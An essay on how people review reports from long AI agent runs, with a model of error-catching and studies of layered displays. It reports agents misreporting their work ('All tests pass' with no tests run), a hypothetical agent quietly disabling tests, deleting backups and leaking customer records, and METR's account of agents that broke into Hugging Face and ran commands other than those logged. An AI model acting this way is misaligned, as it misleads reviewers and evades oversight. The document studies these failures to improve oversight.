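# Completeness and reviewability in reports on long AI agent runs

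## What a long agent run leaves behind, and who reads it

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works towards a goal by using tools. The model reads files, runs commands or sends requests to other computers, receives the results, and picks its next step. Chatbots that only answer questions are not agents, and neither are programs that only finish the line of code someone is typing. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) excluded such code-completion programs when they chose developers to interview about agents for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*.

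People now give agents tasks that take hours or days, and afterwards someone has to decide whether to accept the work. The full record is usually too long for that person to read, so they review a shortened report. Whoever designs the report has to weigh completeness against reviewability. Completeness is the share of consequential actions that the report mentions. An action is consequential if an error in it would do serious damage, be hard to undo, or have effects beyond the task. Reviewability is the chance that a given reviewer, using the report in the time available, finds a consequential error. Extra detail makes a report more complete but, past some length, harder to review, because the reader begins to skim.

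### The log and the agent's own account

A run is everything an agent does on one delegated task, from the instruction to its final message. An action is one logged operation within a run, such as reading a file or running a command. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) sorted the actions of coding agents into reading, writing, executing commands, contacting the network, organising the work (task lists, helper agents) and other. The type is a rough guide to the harm an action can do. Reading a file changes nothing on the computer, but a command can delete a folder, and a network request can send data out irreversibly.

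The log is the full machine record of the actions and their results. A language model only produces text, and the program around it, called a scaffold, carries out the tool calls in that text and records each one as it happens. When the work ends, the model writes a closing message about what it did, called the self-report. The model generates this message by the same process as all its other text, so it can differ from the log. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich give a case in which the self-report included the sentence "All tests pass." The log held twelve actions, and every command among them was a text search through the test files, so the agent had not run any tests.

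The separation between an agent and its log depends on engineering and can fail. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an outside evaluation group, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that some of the agents had found a way to run one command while a different one appeared in the log. It found such substitutions, all small, in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

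People usually see a trace display, the version of the log that an interface presents, rather than the raw log or the self-report alone. The display often mixes recorded actions with the model's running commentary, with little to tell them apart. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report for the research institute Data & Society, observe that many designers start from what the system can supply easily, such as a scrolling list of tool calls, rather than from what a user needs to notice. If the display omits an action, a reviewer may still find it in the log, unless the log omits it too.

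Everyday usage is looser than these definitions. In OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex*, a staff member uses "audit log" for a status file that the company's coding agent, Codex, kept up to date during a long run. The file let the staff member step away for hours and still follow the work. But the agent wrote it, so it is a running self-report, and a reviewer checking the agent would have to compare it with the real log.

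### An invented overnight run

In a hypothetical case, a shop asks an agent to move its customer records to a new database overnight. By morning the agent has taken 600 actions (380 file reads, 150 edits, 60 commands and 10 network requests), four of which matter to the shop's owner.

- Action 212, an edit, disables 12 failing tests out of 1,200.
- Action 305, a command, deletes a folder of old backups.
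- Action 431, a network request, sends real customer records to an outside service.
- Action 588, an edit, shortens a data-retention setting, so that the system will erase records sooner than before.

The agent's self-report reads "Migration complete, all tests pass." The claim about the tests is narrowly true, since the 1,188 tests that still ran did pass. But the report omits all four actions, so its completeness is zero, and it gives the owner no reason to look further. The log contains all four, but they are among 600 actions, and reviewing each action for one minute would take ten hours.

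Some of the four actions may be harmless. The backups may have been due for deletion anyway, and the shop may already pay the outside service to check addresses. The owner can judge whether an action was harmless only after learning that it happened.

### How long the reading takes

Language models process text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word, so a million tokens is about 750,000 words. At 250 words a minute, a normal pace for plain prose, a person needs 50 hours to read them. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate for a log, because file paths, code and error messages slow readers down, while long stretches of repeated output are easy to skip.

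Coding agents routinely reach this scale. *Classifier context rot*, a study of AI models that monitor such agents, reports that the agents' transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, or 25 hours of reading. In the experiment that OpenAI describes, Codex worked for about 25 hours without interruption, used about 13 million tokens and produced about 30,000 lines of code. A token count can include the same text each time the model rereads it, so the log was probably much shorter than 13 million tokens. Even if only a quarter of the total was new text, reading it would take more than 160 hours. The code alone would take over eight hours at one second a line. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each "extremely long", and gave much of the analysis to AI agents that they described as often unreliable.

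Most sessions are far smaller than this (the median in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's collection had 59 actions), but even a small task can leave a longer record than people care to read. Passi and Singh cite an experiment in which researchers asked Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, which two US cities where presidents were born are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to produce two city names. A determined user could read them all in about half an hour, but users often cannot work out from such records why the system chose a tool or why one agent accepted another's answer. The information is also scattered across plans, tool calls and the agents' memory, so shortening the log would not by itself make it easy to audit.

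### What reviewers do instead

In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar and colleagues asked seventeen developers how they supervise agents. All of them used agents regularly, twelve of them daily. They seldom watched an agent work, and most never looked at its reasoning unprompted. They tended to notice problems during a run indirectly, for instance because the run was taking unusually long.

The developers did most of their checking after the run, and they took shortcuts. They assumed that the agent had followed its plan and that code was correct if it passed the tests. They skimmed summaries and lists of changes, trusting that a serious problem would stand out. When they were working with something unfamiliar, they trusted the agent. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month before, shipped a feature in it after reading every line and finding that it looked right.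 A reader can go through everything and still be unable to catch an error, so reviewability depends on the reviewer as well as the report.

These shortcuts would not have been reliable for the overnight run. A plan for the migration would have covered copying and checking the records, but probably not old backups. The test results would have shown no failures because action 212 had removed them. Several of the developers conceded that relying on tests works only if the tests are good, and one wanted people to take full responsibility for them, but the shop's agent could edit its tests. Skimming the 600 entries might have caught the network request, but only if the display showed where the data went and the reader recognised it as real customer data.

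Some developers are more careful. One of the seventeen reads and approves every line of code because colleagues make decisions that depend on someone knowing exactly how it works. *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control* (2025), which combined 13 field observations with a survey of 99 experienced developers, reports that these developers plan before implementing and validate everything the agent produces. This contradicts the earlier evidence less than it seems to, because validating what an agent produced is a different job from reading what it did. Developers typically review a diff, a comparison of the files before and after the run. If the shop keeps its tests and settings alongside its code, actions 212 and 588 would appear in the diff. The deleted backups and the customer records sent to an outside service most likely would not.

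Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026), in *I'm Not Reading All of That*, studied how attention shifts during a task. They asked four software engineers, with experience ranging from under a year to more than ten, to have an agent called Cline write a script that found a particular Excel file and copied data out of it. The engineers put most of their effort into the planning stage, where they read Cline's proposal and answered its questions. Once Cline began producing a lot of code and messages, two of them looked away from the screen, and a third made the remark that gave the paper its title. At the end they checked the Excel file and, when it looked right, did not go on to inspect the code. In a survey straight afterwards, without access to the screen, none could correctly say how many functions the script contained, and only two could summarise what its first function did.

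Four people and one script are too small a sample to support much, and even a careful reviewer might forget the number of functions. The stronger observation is that the engineers looked at the code again only when the output was visibly wrong, and the output of the overnight run would not look wrong.

The interviews also have weaknesses. Twelve of the seventeen developers worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, and the participants mostly gave agents small tasks. Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that participants rarely watched the agents because short runs on simple tasks hardly need watching. Neither study covered how people review an agent's overnight work. They might read it more carefully because more is at stake, or less carefully because there is much more to read. The engineers who gave up on the output of a single script provide weak evidence for the second possibility.

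Scientists have a stronger professional reason to check how a result was reached, and Passi and Singh describe a case where doing so was useful. (Passi also co-wrote the interview study, so the two works are not independent.) Passi and Singh did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that was testing agents on ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies exposed to a small light to compare how fast they moved with the light on and off. The accepted method is to compute the averages for each fly and then average across the flies. The agent skipped the first step and used data from a single fly, whose track had many labels, to represent the whole group. By chance, this fly moved at close to the average speed, so the final numbers fell within the team's tolerance and the run counted as a success.

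The team discovered the shortcut only when it reviewed how the agent had reached its answer, after the output had already passed a check. Ryo, the lead researcher, called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong". Passi and Singh think that asking the agent to explain itself would have been a poor substitute for reading the log, because such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect. The team was also there to evaluate agents, so it had set aside time to read records that most users would not open.

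Passi and Singh ask designers for transparency that is "actionable, not exhaustive", meaning a few cues that let a person recognise a failure while there is still time to act. Ryo had such a cue for another task, in which the agent labelled when a fly's leg was on the ground or in the air. A walking fly moves its left and right legs alternately, so a plot of the two leg tips should show one line rising as the other falls. If it does not, something has gone wrong earlier in the analysis. The check takes seconds, but only someone who knows how flies walk would think of it. It also misses some errors. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them without correcting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs without errors and the plot still looks plausible, but each label may belong to the wrong moment of the fly's movement.

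## How much to show: a simple model of the trade-off

A check like Ryo's plot of fly legs can catch an error only if the display includes the plot, someone looks at it, and that person knows how flies walk. Any review of an agent's work depends on the same kinds of conditions, and we can roughly compare a long report with a short one by estimating the probability of each.

### Complete, available and read

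A log is complete if it records every action, but a report's completeness depends only on the consequential ones. The shop's overnight migration had a complete log and a self-report that scored zero for completeness. A display of all 600 actions would score 100%, and so would a half-page report describing only actions 212, 305, 431 and 588.

Those two reports are equally complete, but one takes hours to read and the other a couple of minutes. They differ in reviewability, which is the chance that a particular reviewer, in the time available, finds a consequential error from what the report shows. The same list of 600 actions could be highly reviewable for a database specialist with a free day and almost useless to the shop's owner before opening time.

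A record can also be available without anyone having read it. If customers complain that their data has leaked, an investigator can search the log for network requests and find action 431 within minutes, because the investigator knows what to look for. On the morning after the run, the log is much less useful to the owner, who has no reason to suspect a leak.

### Three chances multiplied

The model is one line:

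*chance of catching an error = chance that the report shows it × chance that the reviewer reaches it × chance that the reviewer recognises it*

Each chance is conditional on the previous step succeeding. If the log is wrong, as when METR found agents running one command while another appeared in the record, the first chance is zero and the others do not matter.

Researchers in radiology have long divided missed diagnoses in a similar way. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes work by Kundel and Nodine, who tracked radiologists' eyes as they searched chest X-rays for lung nodules. In about 30% of the errors, the radiologist never looked at the nodule (a search error). In another 25%, the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, which the researchers counted as a failure of recognition. In the other 45%, the radiologist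 looked for longer and still made the wrong judgement. The radiologists had therefore looked at about 70% of the nodules they missed. These proportions vary with the task, so we can't use them to estimate the proportions for agent logs. *What do we know about volumetric medical image interpretation?* reports that search errors almost disappeared in one kind of 3D colon scan.

Suppose the shop's owner has 30 minutes for the review, one of the 600 actions contains an error, and the owner has a 90% chance of recognising the error when they reach it. At 30 seconds per action, the owner can read 60 actions from the raw log, or a tenth of it. The log includes every action, so the chance of catching the error is 1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

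Now suppose a filter, which might be a set of rules or another AI model, highlights 20 actions. The owner can review all 20, spending 90 seconds on each. If the filter has a recall of 0.5, meaning it flags half of the important actions, the chance of catching the error is 0.5 × 1 × 0.9, or 45%. That is five times the chance without the filter, although the display now leaves out 580 actions.

The filter does not have to be very good to be worth using. Recognition is the same with or without highlighting, so it cancels out, and highlighting is better once the filter's recall exceeds 0.1, the share of the log that the owner could read unaided. Picking 20 actions at random would give a recall of only 0.03, so the filter has to do about three times better than chance. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output, defines the share that reviewers can cover as the coverage ratio, which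 is the reviewing time available divided by the number of items times the time each one needs. The shop has half an hour to review a log that needs five hours, so its ratio is 0.1. If the agent took twice as many actions, the ratio would halve, and so would the recall at which highlighting breaks even.

The 9% also depends on the owner picking the 60 actions at random. An owner who reads from the top of the log until time runs out will stop at action 60, before the first consequential action, which is number 212.

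### A fault that the filter never flags

These figures describe one run. Suppose the shop keeps using the agent for nightly maintenance, and every run contains the same fault, a request that sends real customer records to an outside service. The filter ignores the request every night because the service's address is on an approved list.

A filter with a recall of 0.5 may catch every kind of error half the time, or it may always catch half the kinds and never the rest. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, draw this distinction for people who overlook things in plain sight. They call a miss stochastic if it happens at random, and deterministic if it happens whenever the target appears in a specific place in a particular scene. A second look can catch a stochastic miss but not a deterministic one. A filter built from fixed rules gives the same answer to the same action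 every time, so its misses are deterministic. A language model's answers vary more, but if its instructions leave out a type of error, they leave it out on every run.

If the owner reads 60 random actions a night, the chance of finding the fault is 9% each night and more than 99.99% over 100 nights. If the owner reads only the highlighted actions, the chance stays at zero. The owner could instead split the 30 minutes, spending 24 on 16 highlighted actions and six on 12 random ones (30 seconds each) from the 584 that the filter did not highlight. Reading those 12 gives a 1.85% chance of finding the fault on any one night and about an 85% chance over 100 nights.

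| How the owner spends 30 minutes | Chance of catching a given error in one run | Chance of finding a recurring, never-flagged fault within 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 60 random actions | 9% | over 99.9% |
| 20 highlighted actions | 45% | 0% |
| 16 highlighted and 12 random | about 37% | about 85% |

The split lowers the chance of catching the error on a single run by eight percentage points if the 20 highlighted actions are equally likely to contain it. The loss is smaller if the filter ranks its picks and the owner drops the weakest four. The random sample still takes 54 nights on average to find the fault, so the shop might leak customer records for almost two months. The owner can also use the sample to estimate how much the filter misses in general.

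*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) found a similar pattern in a simulation of benefit payments. SNAP is the American programme that helps poor households buy food, and from October 2027 states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of its cost. The simulation used federal audit data to compare ways of double-checking cases before payment. In one, an AI tool flags discrepancies in the documents, such as a wage that does not match the payslip. It cannot flag income from a job the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the documents points to it. Checking only the flags brought 19 of 27 jurisdictions below 6%. Checking the flags first and then reviewing unflagged cases in the ordinary way brought 26 below.

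This study did not test a real AI tool. Chohlas-Wood assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the documents, that checking a flag would take five minutes, and that an ordinary check would take ten minutes for each part of a case and succeed half the time. The more useful result is that flags alone could rescue anywhere from 14 to 27 jurisdictions, depending on which kinds of error the AI could see, while the combined method could rescue 25 to 27. A combined review is therefore a hedge against being wrong about which errors the AI misses. But its extra reviews followed a statistical risk score, which also systematically misses some kinds of error, unlike random reading.

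*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026), by Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, gives formal support for random checks. Its procedure audits every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and "spot-checks" the rest with a small probability, γ. Only audits reveal errors, so the procedure gives more weight to the rare ones found by spot-checks. With a γ of 2%, each counts as 50 errors. The procedure then raises or lowers the threshold to keep the share of errors that escape audit close to a chosen target.

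The expected share differs from the target by at most (1/η + 1/γ)/n, where η is the size of the threshold's adjustments and n is the expected number of errors. This bound holds even if the confidence scores are worthless, but it becomes infinite if γ is zero. It is also only useful for long series. With a γ of 2%, the spot-check term is 50/n, which is five percentage points after 1,000 errors but far above 100% for one night with four errors. Gibbs and colleagues also assume that an auditor who looks at an error always corrects it, so the third chance in the formula is 1 in their setting.

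### Errors that span several actions, or none

The formula treats each error as located in a single action. Some errors appear only when a reader compares two actions, for example one that switches off a safety check and a later one that relies on that check. A random sample of 60 out of 600 actions has only about a 1% chance of including both. Highlighting does no better unless the filter flags both.

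Other errors are omissions. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked people to use a web-browsing agent, Magentic-UI, to collect all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site. In most of the failed attempts, the agent never scrolled down to the appetiser section. The log of such a run can be complete and still contain no faulty action to highlight. In a later experiment, a participant said they could check particular facts but had to trust that the search had been thorough.

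A run, such as the overnight migration, may also contain several errors. If all four consequential actions were mistakes, 60 random readings would catch at least one of them about 31% of the time. But finding one error can make people worse at finding the next. Radiologists call this "satisfaction of search" or, more recently, subsequent search misses. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* reports a study in which recognition errors were 20% higher when an image contained several abnormalities than when it contained one. The SNAP simulation assumes a similar effect. Its reviewers do not search the rest of a case after checking its flags, which is one reason the combined method fails in the District of Columbia.

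### Reading faster

In the formula, the owner recognises an error 90% of the time, whether they spend 30 seconds or 90 on an action. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, uses a more realistic curve from Koopman's search theory of the 1940s. The chance of finding an existing defect within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Each extra minute therefore raises the chance by less than the one before.

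If a 90-second reading has a 90% chance of catching the error on this curve, a 30-second reading has only a 54% chance. The chance of catching the error in the raw log then falls from 9% to 5.4%, and the recall at which highlighting breaks even falls to 0.06. The split budget's random readings are the quick ones, so its chance of finding the recurring fault within 100 nights drops from 85% to 67%. Reading four random actions for 90 seconds each would find the fault only 46% of the time. On this curve, spending three seconds on each of the 600 actions would give a 7.4% chance of catching the error, which is better than 5.4%. But few people can understand a command in three seconds, so the curve is unreliable for very short readings.

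Patent offices provide evidence that hurried reviewers become more lenient. In research cited by *Flow-by-Flow*, examiners whose promotions cut the hours they had for each application searched less and granted more patents, and those patents were on average less likely to be valid.

### Recognition depends on the error and the reader

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured recognition more directly in *Looks Fine to Me*. They had 36 people complete short Python tasks with a coding agent, whose code sometimes contained a planted defect that passed the supplied checks. The instructions warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed 28 of the 71 planted defects (39%). The rate ranged from 8% to 75% across tasks, and from 17% among beginners to 57% among advanced programmers, though these two groups had only six and seven people.

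In 65 of the 71 cases, the participant did some checking beyond the compulsory step, but in only 35 did the checking produce evidence that could expose the defect. In 30 of those 35 cases (86%), the participant understood the evidence. One defect, for example, made a billing function ignore refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should come to zero.

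The assumed 0.9 is therefore about right for a reader who already has the evidence that reveals the problem, and much too high for one who has only the agent's output. A log entry may provide that evidence, as when the entry for action 431 shows a customer's name and address going to an unfamiliar company, or it may show only "POST request, status 200". If recognition is 0.4, the chance of a catch falls to 4% for the raw log and 20% for the highlighted actions, and break-even recall is still 0.1. The 100-night figures are affected more, because they treat every reading as an independent chance to catch the problem. A reader who doesn't know what a POST request is could miss the same entry every week, which would make the reader's misses as systematic as the filter's.

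In 34 of the 43 cases where people missed a defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. Highlighting may increase this misplaced confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people an interface that marked the relevant passages of a log and listed the agent's assumptions. Accuracy rose from 73% to 77%, too small a difference to mean much in a group that size. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface and 3.6 without it.

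### Whether reviewing makes the reviewer worse

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer doesn't change between the first night and the hundredth. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is wrong because "oversight degrades the overseer". They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the ironies of automation. As a machine takes over more of the work, the operator gets less practice and is least prepared when the machine fails. They add that agents produce material faster than anyone can review it, and that people who approve one request after another stop paying attention.

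This is a position paper, and most of its evidence comes from older kinds of automation, AI writing aids, or developers' accounts of their own fatigue. Passi also co-wrote the interview study of 17 developers that it relies on. None of the evidence comes from observing people over months of reviewing agents' work. Dissanayake and colleagues found that frequent users of agents were no better or worse than others at fixing silent defects, but their study covered a single session, so it cannot show whether anyone's skill had declined.

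If recognition declines equally for every kind of display, highlighting keeps its fivefold advantage, but the chance of catching anything shrinks. The decline might be unequal, because a reviewer who sees only highlighted actions may forget what ordinary ones look like. Reading randomly chosen actions could slow that loss, though nobody seems to have tested this.

The 30 minutes may shrink as well. One person whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless." Lijo tested the effect of misplaced trust on an AI reviewer of short financial briefs. When told that the drafting AI's error rate was a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react differently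 to such misinformation. Workload also reduces checking in the mathematical model in *Queue & AI* (2026), where each minute of checking delays the tasks waiting behind it, so a reviewer with a long queue checks only the drafts that look riskiest.

Mitchell and colleagues argue against the view that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results to evaluate, they say, whereas an agent asks its user to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way, and agents are changing too fast for habits to settle. The experiment with planted defects gives some support to the idea that people adapt. After participants had seen how their first three solutions fared, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They may have just learned to expect a trap, though, and their alertness seemed to fade quickly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects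 that came straight after an obvious failure, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between, and only six people were in that second group.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that better displays and logs are necessary but not sufficient, because no interface alone can fully deal with the fatigue of long approval sessions or with a mismatch between the user's abilities and the system. They also describe a possible feedback loop, which they present as a risk and do not measure. If developers train agents on users' approvals, and tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident reports that are easy to skim. In the formula's terms, the amount the agent shows would fall along with the amount the reviewer recognises.

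One of their remedies is to measure recognition by planting known errors, called canaries, in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewer catches. A falling count would be a reason for a break, a change of task or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring can turn into workplace surveillance, and that a measure loses its value once people work to satisfy it. Planted errors also use up reading time. One planted among the highlighted actions would take 90 seconds, a twentieth of the shop owner's half hour. And canaries test only for errors that somebody thought of planting, so the filter and the canaries would both miss a type of error that neither the filter's designer nor the tester had imagined.

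## Layered summaries that open into detail

All the displays compared so far give the shop's owner one list, either the full 600 actions or a selection from them. A layered report holds several versions of the same run, from a few sentences down to the full log, and the reader moves between them. Designers call this progressive disclosure. The interface first shows the few things most people need and keeps the rest a click away. Jakob Nielsen, a usability consultant, helped popularise the term for software that keeps rarely used options on a second screen. Moving from a summary to the detail behind it is called drilling down.

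In *The eyes have it*, Shneiderman (1996) gave designers of visual displays an "information-seeking mantra", which is "overview first, zoom and filter, then details on demand". He called it "only a starting point". It suits someone who arrives with a question, such as an investigator tracing a data leak. The shop's owner has no question on the morning after the run, so the overview has to show what is worth looking into.

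### Five layers for the overnight run

A layered report on the migration might look like this.

| Layer | What the owner sees | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Migration finished. 1,188 of 1,200 tests pass; the agent disabled the other 12. Four of 600 actions need a decision. | 3 sentences |
| Exceptions | Actions 212, 305, 431 and 588, with a line on each | 4 lines |
| Stages | Survey of the old system (180 actions), code changes (110), copying (130), address checks (100), settings and clean-up (80) | 5 lines |
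| Step list | A line for each action | 600 lines |
| Raw log | Every action in full, with its result | 600 entries |

The first two layers take about a minute to read. That leaves the owner about seven minutes for each of the four actions, enough to open the raw entry for action 431 and see which customers' details went to which company. The stages also show the order of events. Copying runs from action 291 to 420, so the owner can see that the agent deleted the old backups, at action 305, before it finished copying the records.

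An exception is an action that breaks a limit someone set in advance, such as a ban on sending customer data outside the shop's systems. If nobody set the relevant limit, the action appears only in the lower layers, which the owner may never read.

### Links, counts and the bottom layer

Three rules make the upper layers less likely to mislead. One is that each sentence should link to the actions it rests on. "All tests pass" would have to link to the output of the test command, where the owner would find 1,188 results instead of 1,200. The link should lead to the machine's record, not to more of the agent's own text. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues watched people order a pizza through an agent, and one of them also wanted garlic puffs and fries. The agent's running account listed three items added to the cart, and the person believed it, but the cart in the browser held two. Developers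 seem to know about this problem. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve regular users of coding agents, who doubted the agents' summaries and preferred displays built on observable actions.

Links from a summary to its details have to stay easy to reach, and a software maker can move them, as Anthropic did when it changed the default display of its coding agent, Claude Code. Links also can't reveal an action the summary leaves out, because the summary has no sentence about that action to link from.

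Counts can expose some omissions, so the second rule is that numbers should carry over from layer to layer. The five stages add up to 600 actions, and 1,188 passing tests plus 12 disabled ones make 1,200. If the stages added up to 590, the owner would know that something was missing without opening anything. Carrying numbers over also helps expose errors of scale. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) spoke to a researcher who discovered by accident that an agent had capped a sample at 20 instead of 2,000. A summary that included the sample size would have exposed the mistake to anyone who knew the experiment's design.

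The third rule is that no consequential step should appear only in the step list or the raw log. Suppose the exceptions layer omits action 431, and the fourth stage reads "Checked customer addresses (100 actions)". The owner has no reason to prefer one stage to another, so they open one of the five at random and read 60 actions at 30 seconds each. If they recognise the error 90% of the time, as assumed earlier, their chance of catching it is 1/5 × 60/100 × 0.9, or about 11%, compared with 9% from reading 60 random entries in the raw log.

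Now suppose the layers beneath stay the same but the line reads "Checked customer addresses with an outside service". If the mention of an outside service leads the owner to open that stage first, the chance rises to 60/100 × 0.9, or 54%. If the line instead reads "Sent real customer records to an outside company to check addresses", the owner doesn't need to open anything and the chance is 90%.

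### Why readers leave a layer closed

Magentic-UI, the agent in the pizza task, already had a layered display. It showed a plan, a summary for each group of actions, the individual actions, and screenshots linked to those actions. In the first of their three studies, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave twelve employees of a large technology firm an hour with it. Each person ran three tasks at once, to imitate how people leave agents working while they do something else.

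Excluding attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the person and the agent together got the pizza order wrong in one of nine attempts and a list of tuna appetisers wrong in five of ten. They were wrong in ten of twelve attempts at the third task, which was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six of those attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three of the six people noticed, but none of the three found the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, where residents pay a different price. Only two people noticed that, one because Magentic-UI asked and one because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

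These figures are failure rates for the pair, so they don't show how often a reviewer overlooks an error. How people used the layers is more informative. Four of the twelve concentrated on the final result instead of the record of how the agent reached it, and four others checked further only if something in the result looked unlikely. One of them described having a summary at the top and said, "I can click into it if I see signs of inaccuracy". Three people doubted the agent's process but decided not to check. One had seen that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website, which they said "kinda defeats the point", but trusted it anyway.

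This is a reasonable way to spend limited time. Opening a layer takes the same few minutes whether or not it contains an error, and the reader can decide whether to open it only from what is visible while it is closed. The method fails when an error doesn't show in the outcome. For example, a saving based on a guessed price looks like any other dollar amount.

Other groups report the same selective reading. Of the 14 researchers who tried Atlas, a workspace for reviewing long research runs, 13 said they normally skim an agent's output for what looks important, and only two said they read it from beginning to end. Six of them then used Atlas in their own work for about a week. Most of the six stayed in the chat panel and did not find the other views of their results without help.

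### When the process looks reasonable

A designer might respond by putting a clear account of the agent's process at the top, so that readers don't have to open anything to see how it reached its answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested this idea in their second study, again with twelve people, eight of whom had taken part in the first. Participants imagined returning to a finished task and had to decide whether the answer was correct. They saw three designs, with different tasks for each:

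- Flowchart, a diagram of the agent's main steps in sequence.
- Citation, a short written justification whose underlined phrases open the relevant screenshots.
- Specification, a checklist of what a correct answer requires, together with a list of assumptions the agent made that the user had not specified.

| Design | Correct judgements when the agent was wrong | Correct judgements on all tasks | Average time per task |
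|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 57% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 63% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 77% | 525 seconds |

The design that showed the process most clearly was the worst at exposing wrong answers. Six participants who accepted a wrong answer explained that the agent's steps seemed sensible. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable", and added that they might have followed a similar process.

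People were comparing the agent's steps with the ones they would have taken. This sometimes revealed a bad plan: one participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, which the task required. But many errors occur inside a step that belongs in the plan. The agent should look up the youth price, and a box marked "find ticket prices" looks the same whether it found the price or guessed it. The stages of the overnight run have the same weakness, since a careful engineer would also survey, change code, copy, check and clean up.

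A reasonable process is weak evidence that an answer is right, because wrong runs usually have one too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are wrong, and the process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 85% of the runs with wrong ones. A reader who sees a reasonable process should then raise the chance of a right answer from 50% to only 0.95/(0.95 + 0.85), or about 53%. Participants treated a reasonable process as much stronger evidence than that.

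The study can't establish the ranking of the three designs, because participants had only two wrong answers to find with each, on different tasks, and the gap between best and worst is about six judgements out of 23. The winning design, the Specification, also took the longest. People using it went back to the original record eight times to work out what the agent had done, compared with four times for the Flowchart and twice for the Citation. One of them complained that the context was "very torn apart". When eight of the participants ranked the displays by how well they supported checking, the full Magentic-UI record came first on average, although it came last when all twelve ranked them by preference.

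### A better interface that caught no more errors

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the interface that seemed to be needed after the first two. It included the Specification's checklist, with a green tick for each requirement the agent had met, a yellow question mark for each unknown and a red cross for each contradiction. Every requirement and assumption linked to highlighted passages in the full record. Twelve new participants judged four answers with this interface and four with the plain record, and half of the answers in each set were wrong. Participants had about five minutes per answer and could use the web freely.

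People who correctly spotted a wrong answer took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 seconds with the old one, but this gain is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval for the difference includes zero. The small rise in accuracy described earlier came to two more correct judgements out of 48. The study's averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each interface, and rejected two fewer right answers with the new one.

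The rise in confidence among people who accepted wrong answers is more worrying, because low confidence had been a useful warning. With the old interface, these people were on average 1.4 points less confident, on the seven-point scale, than people who accepted right answers. With the new interface, the gap disappeared. This result also rests on a few people, with 11 missed errors in each condition, and the confidence interval for the rise only just excludes zero.

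The green ticks may be part of the reason. The researchers wrote the checklists and highlights by hand, following the agent's own account, so they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met. This realistically imitates a summary built on a self-report, but it breaks the rule that links should end in the machine's record. One participant doubted the ticks because they looked "100% confident". Another accepted the answer because the plan, requirements and assumptions seemed sensible, as people had done with the flowchart. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic, and miss errors elsewhere.

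The results might differ in either direction outside the laboratory. Many participants redid the task in the browser, which may have hidden a benefit of the new interface, and several said they would not do that in everyday life. A working product would need software to write the checklists, and that software would add its own mistakes. The tasks were also all questions with a right answer, and none involved side effects such as a deleted backup.

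### Finding facts faster

Three other tools from 2026 look more successful, but their evaluations measured different things. AgentGUI (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) shows a run at four levels of detail, from a timeline of how long each activity took to the raw terminal output. Eight people used both AgentGUI and a standard dashboard for the same agent to answer questions about runs in which the agent trained an image classifier or improved a prompt for medical questions. They took 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 with the dashboard, and answered 93% correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the dashboard.

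Part of that gap in accuracy comes from the 50% score with the dashboard. More importantly, the quiz questions were about facts in the record, such as how the agent had spent its time or which files it had produced, and they came with guidance on roughly where to look. A reviewer of an overnight run has to work out on their own which questions to ask and where to find the answers. Zhao and colleagues call their sample small and rather homogeneous.

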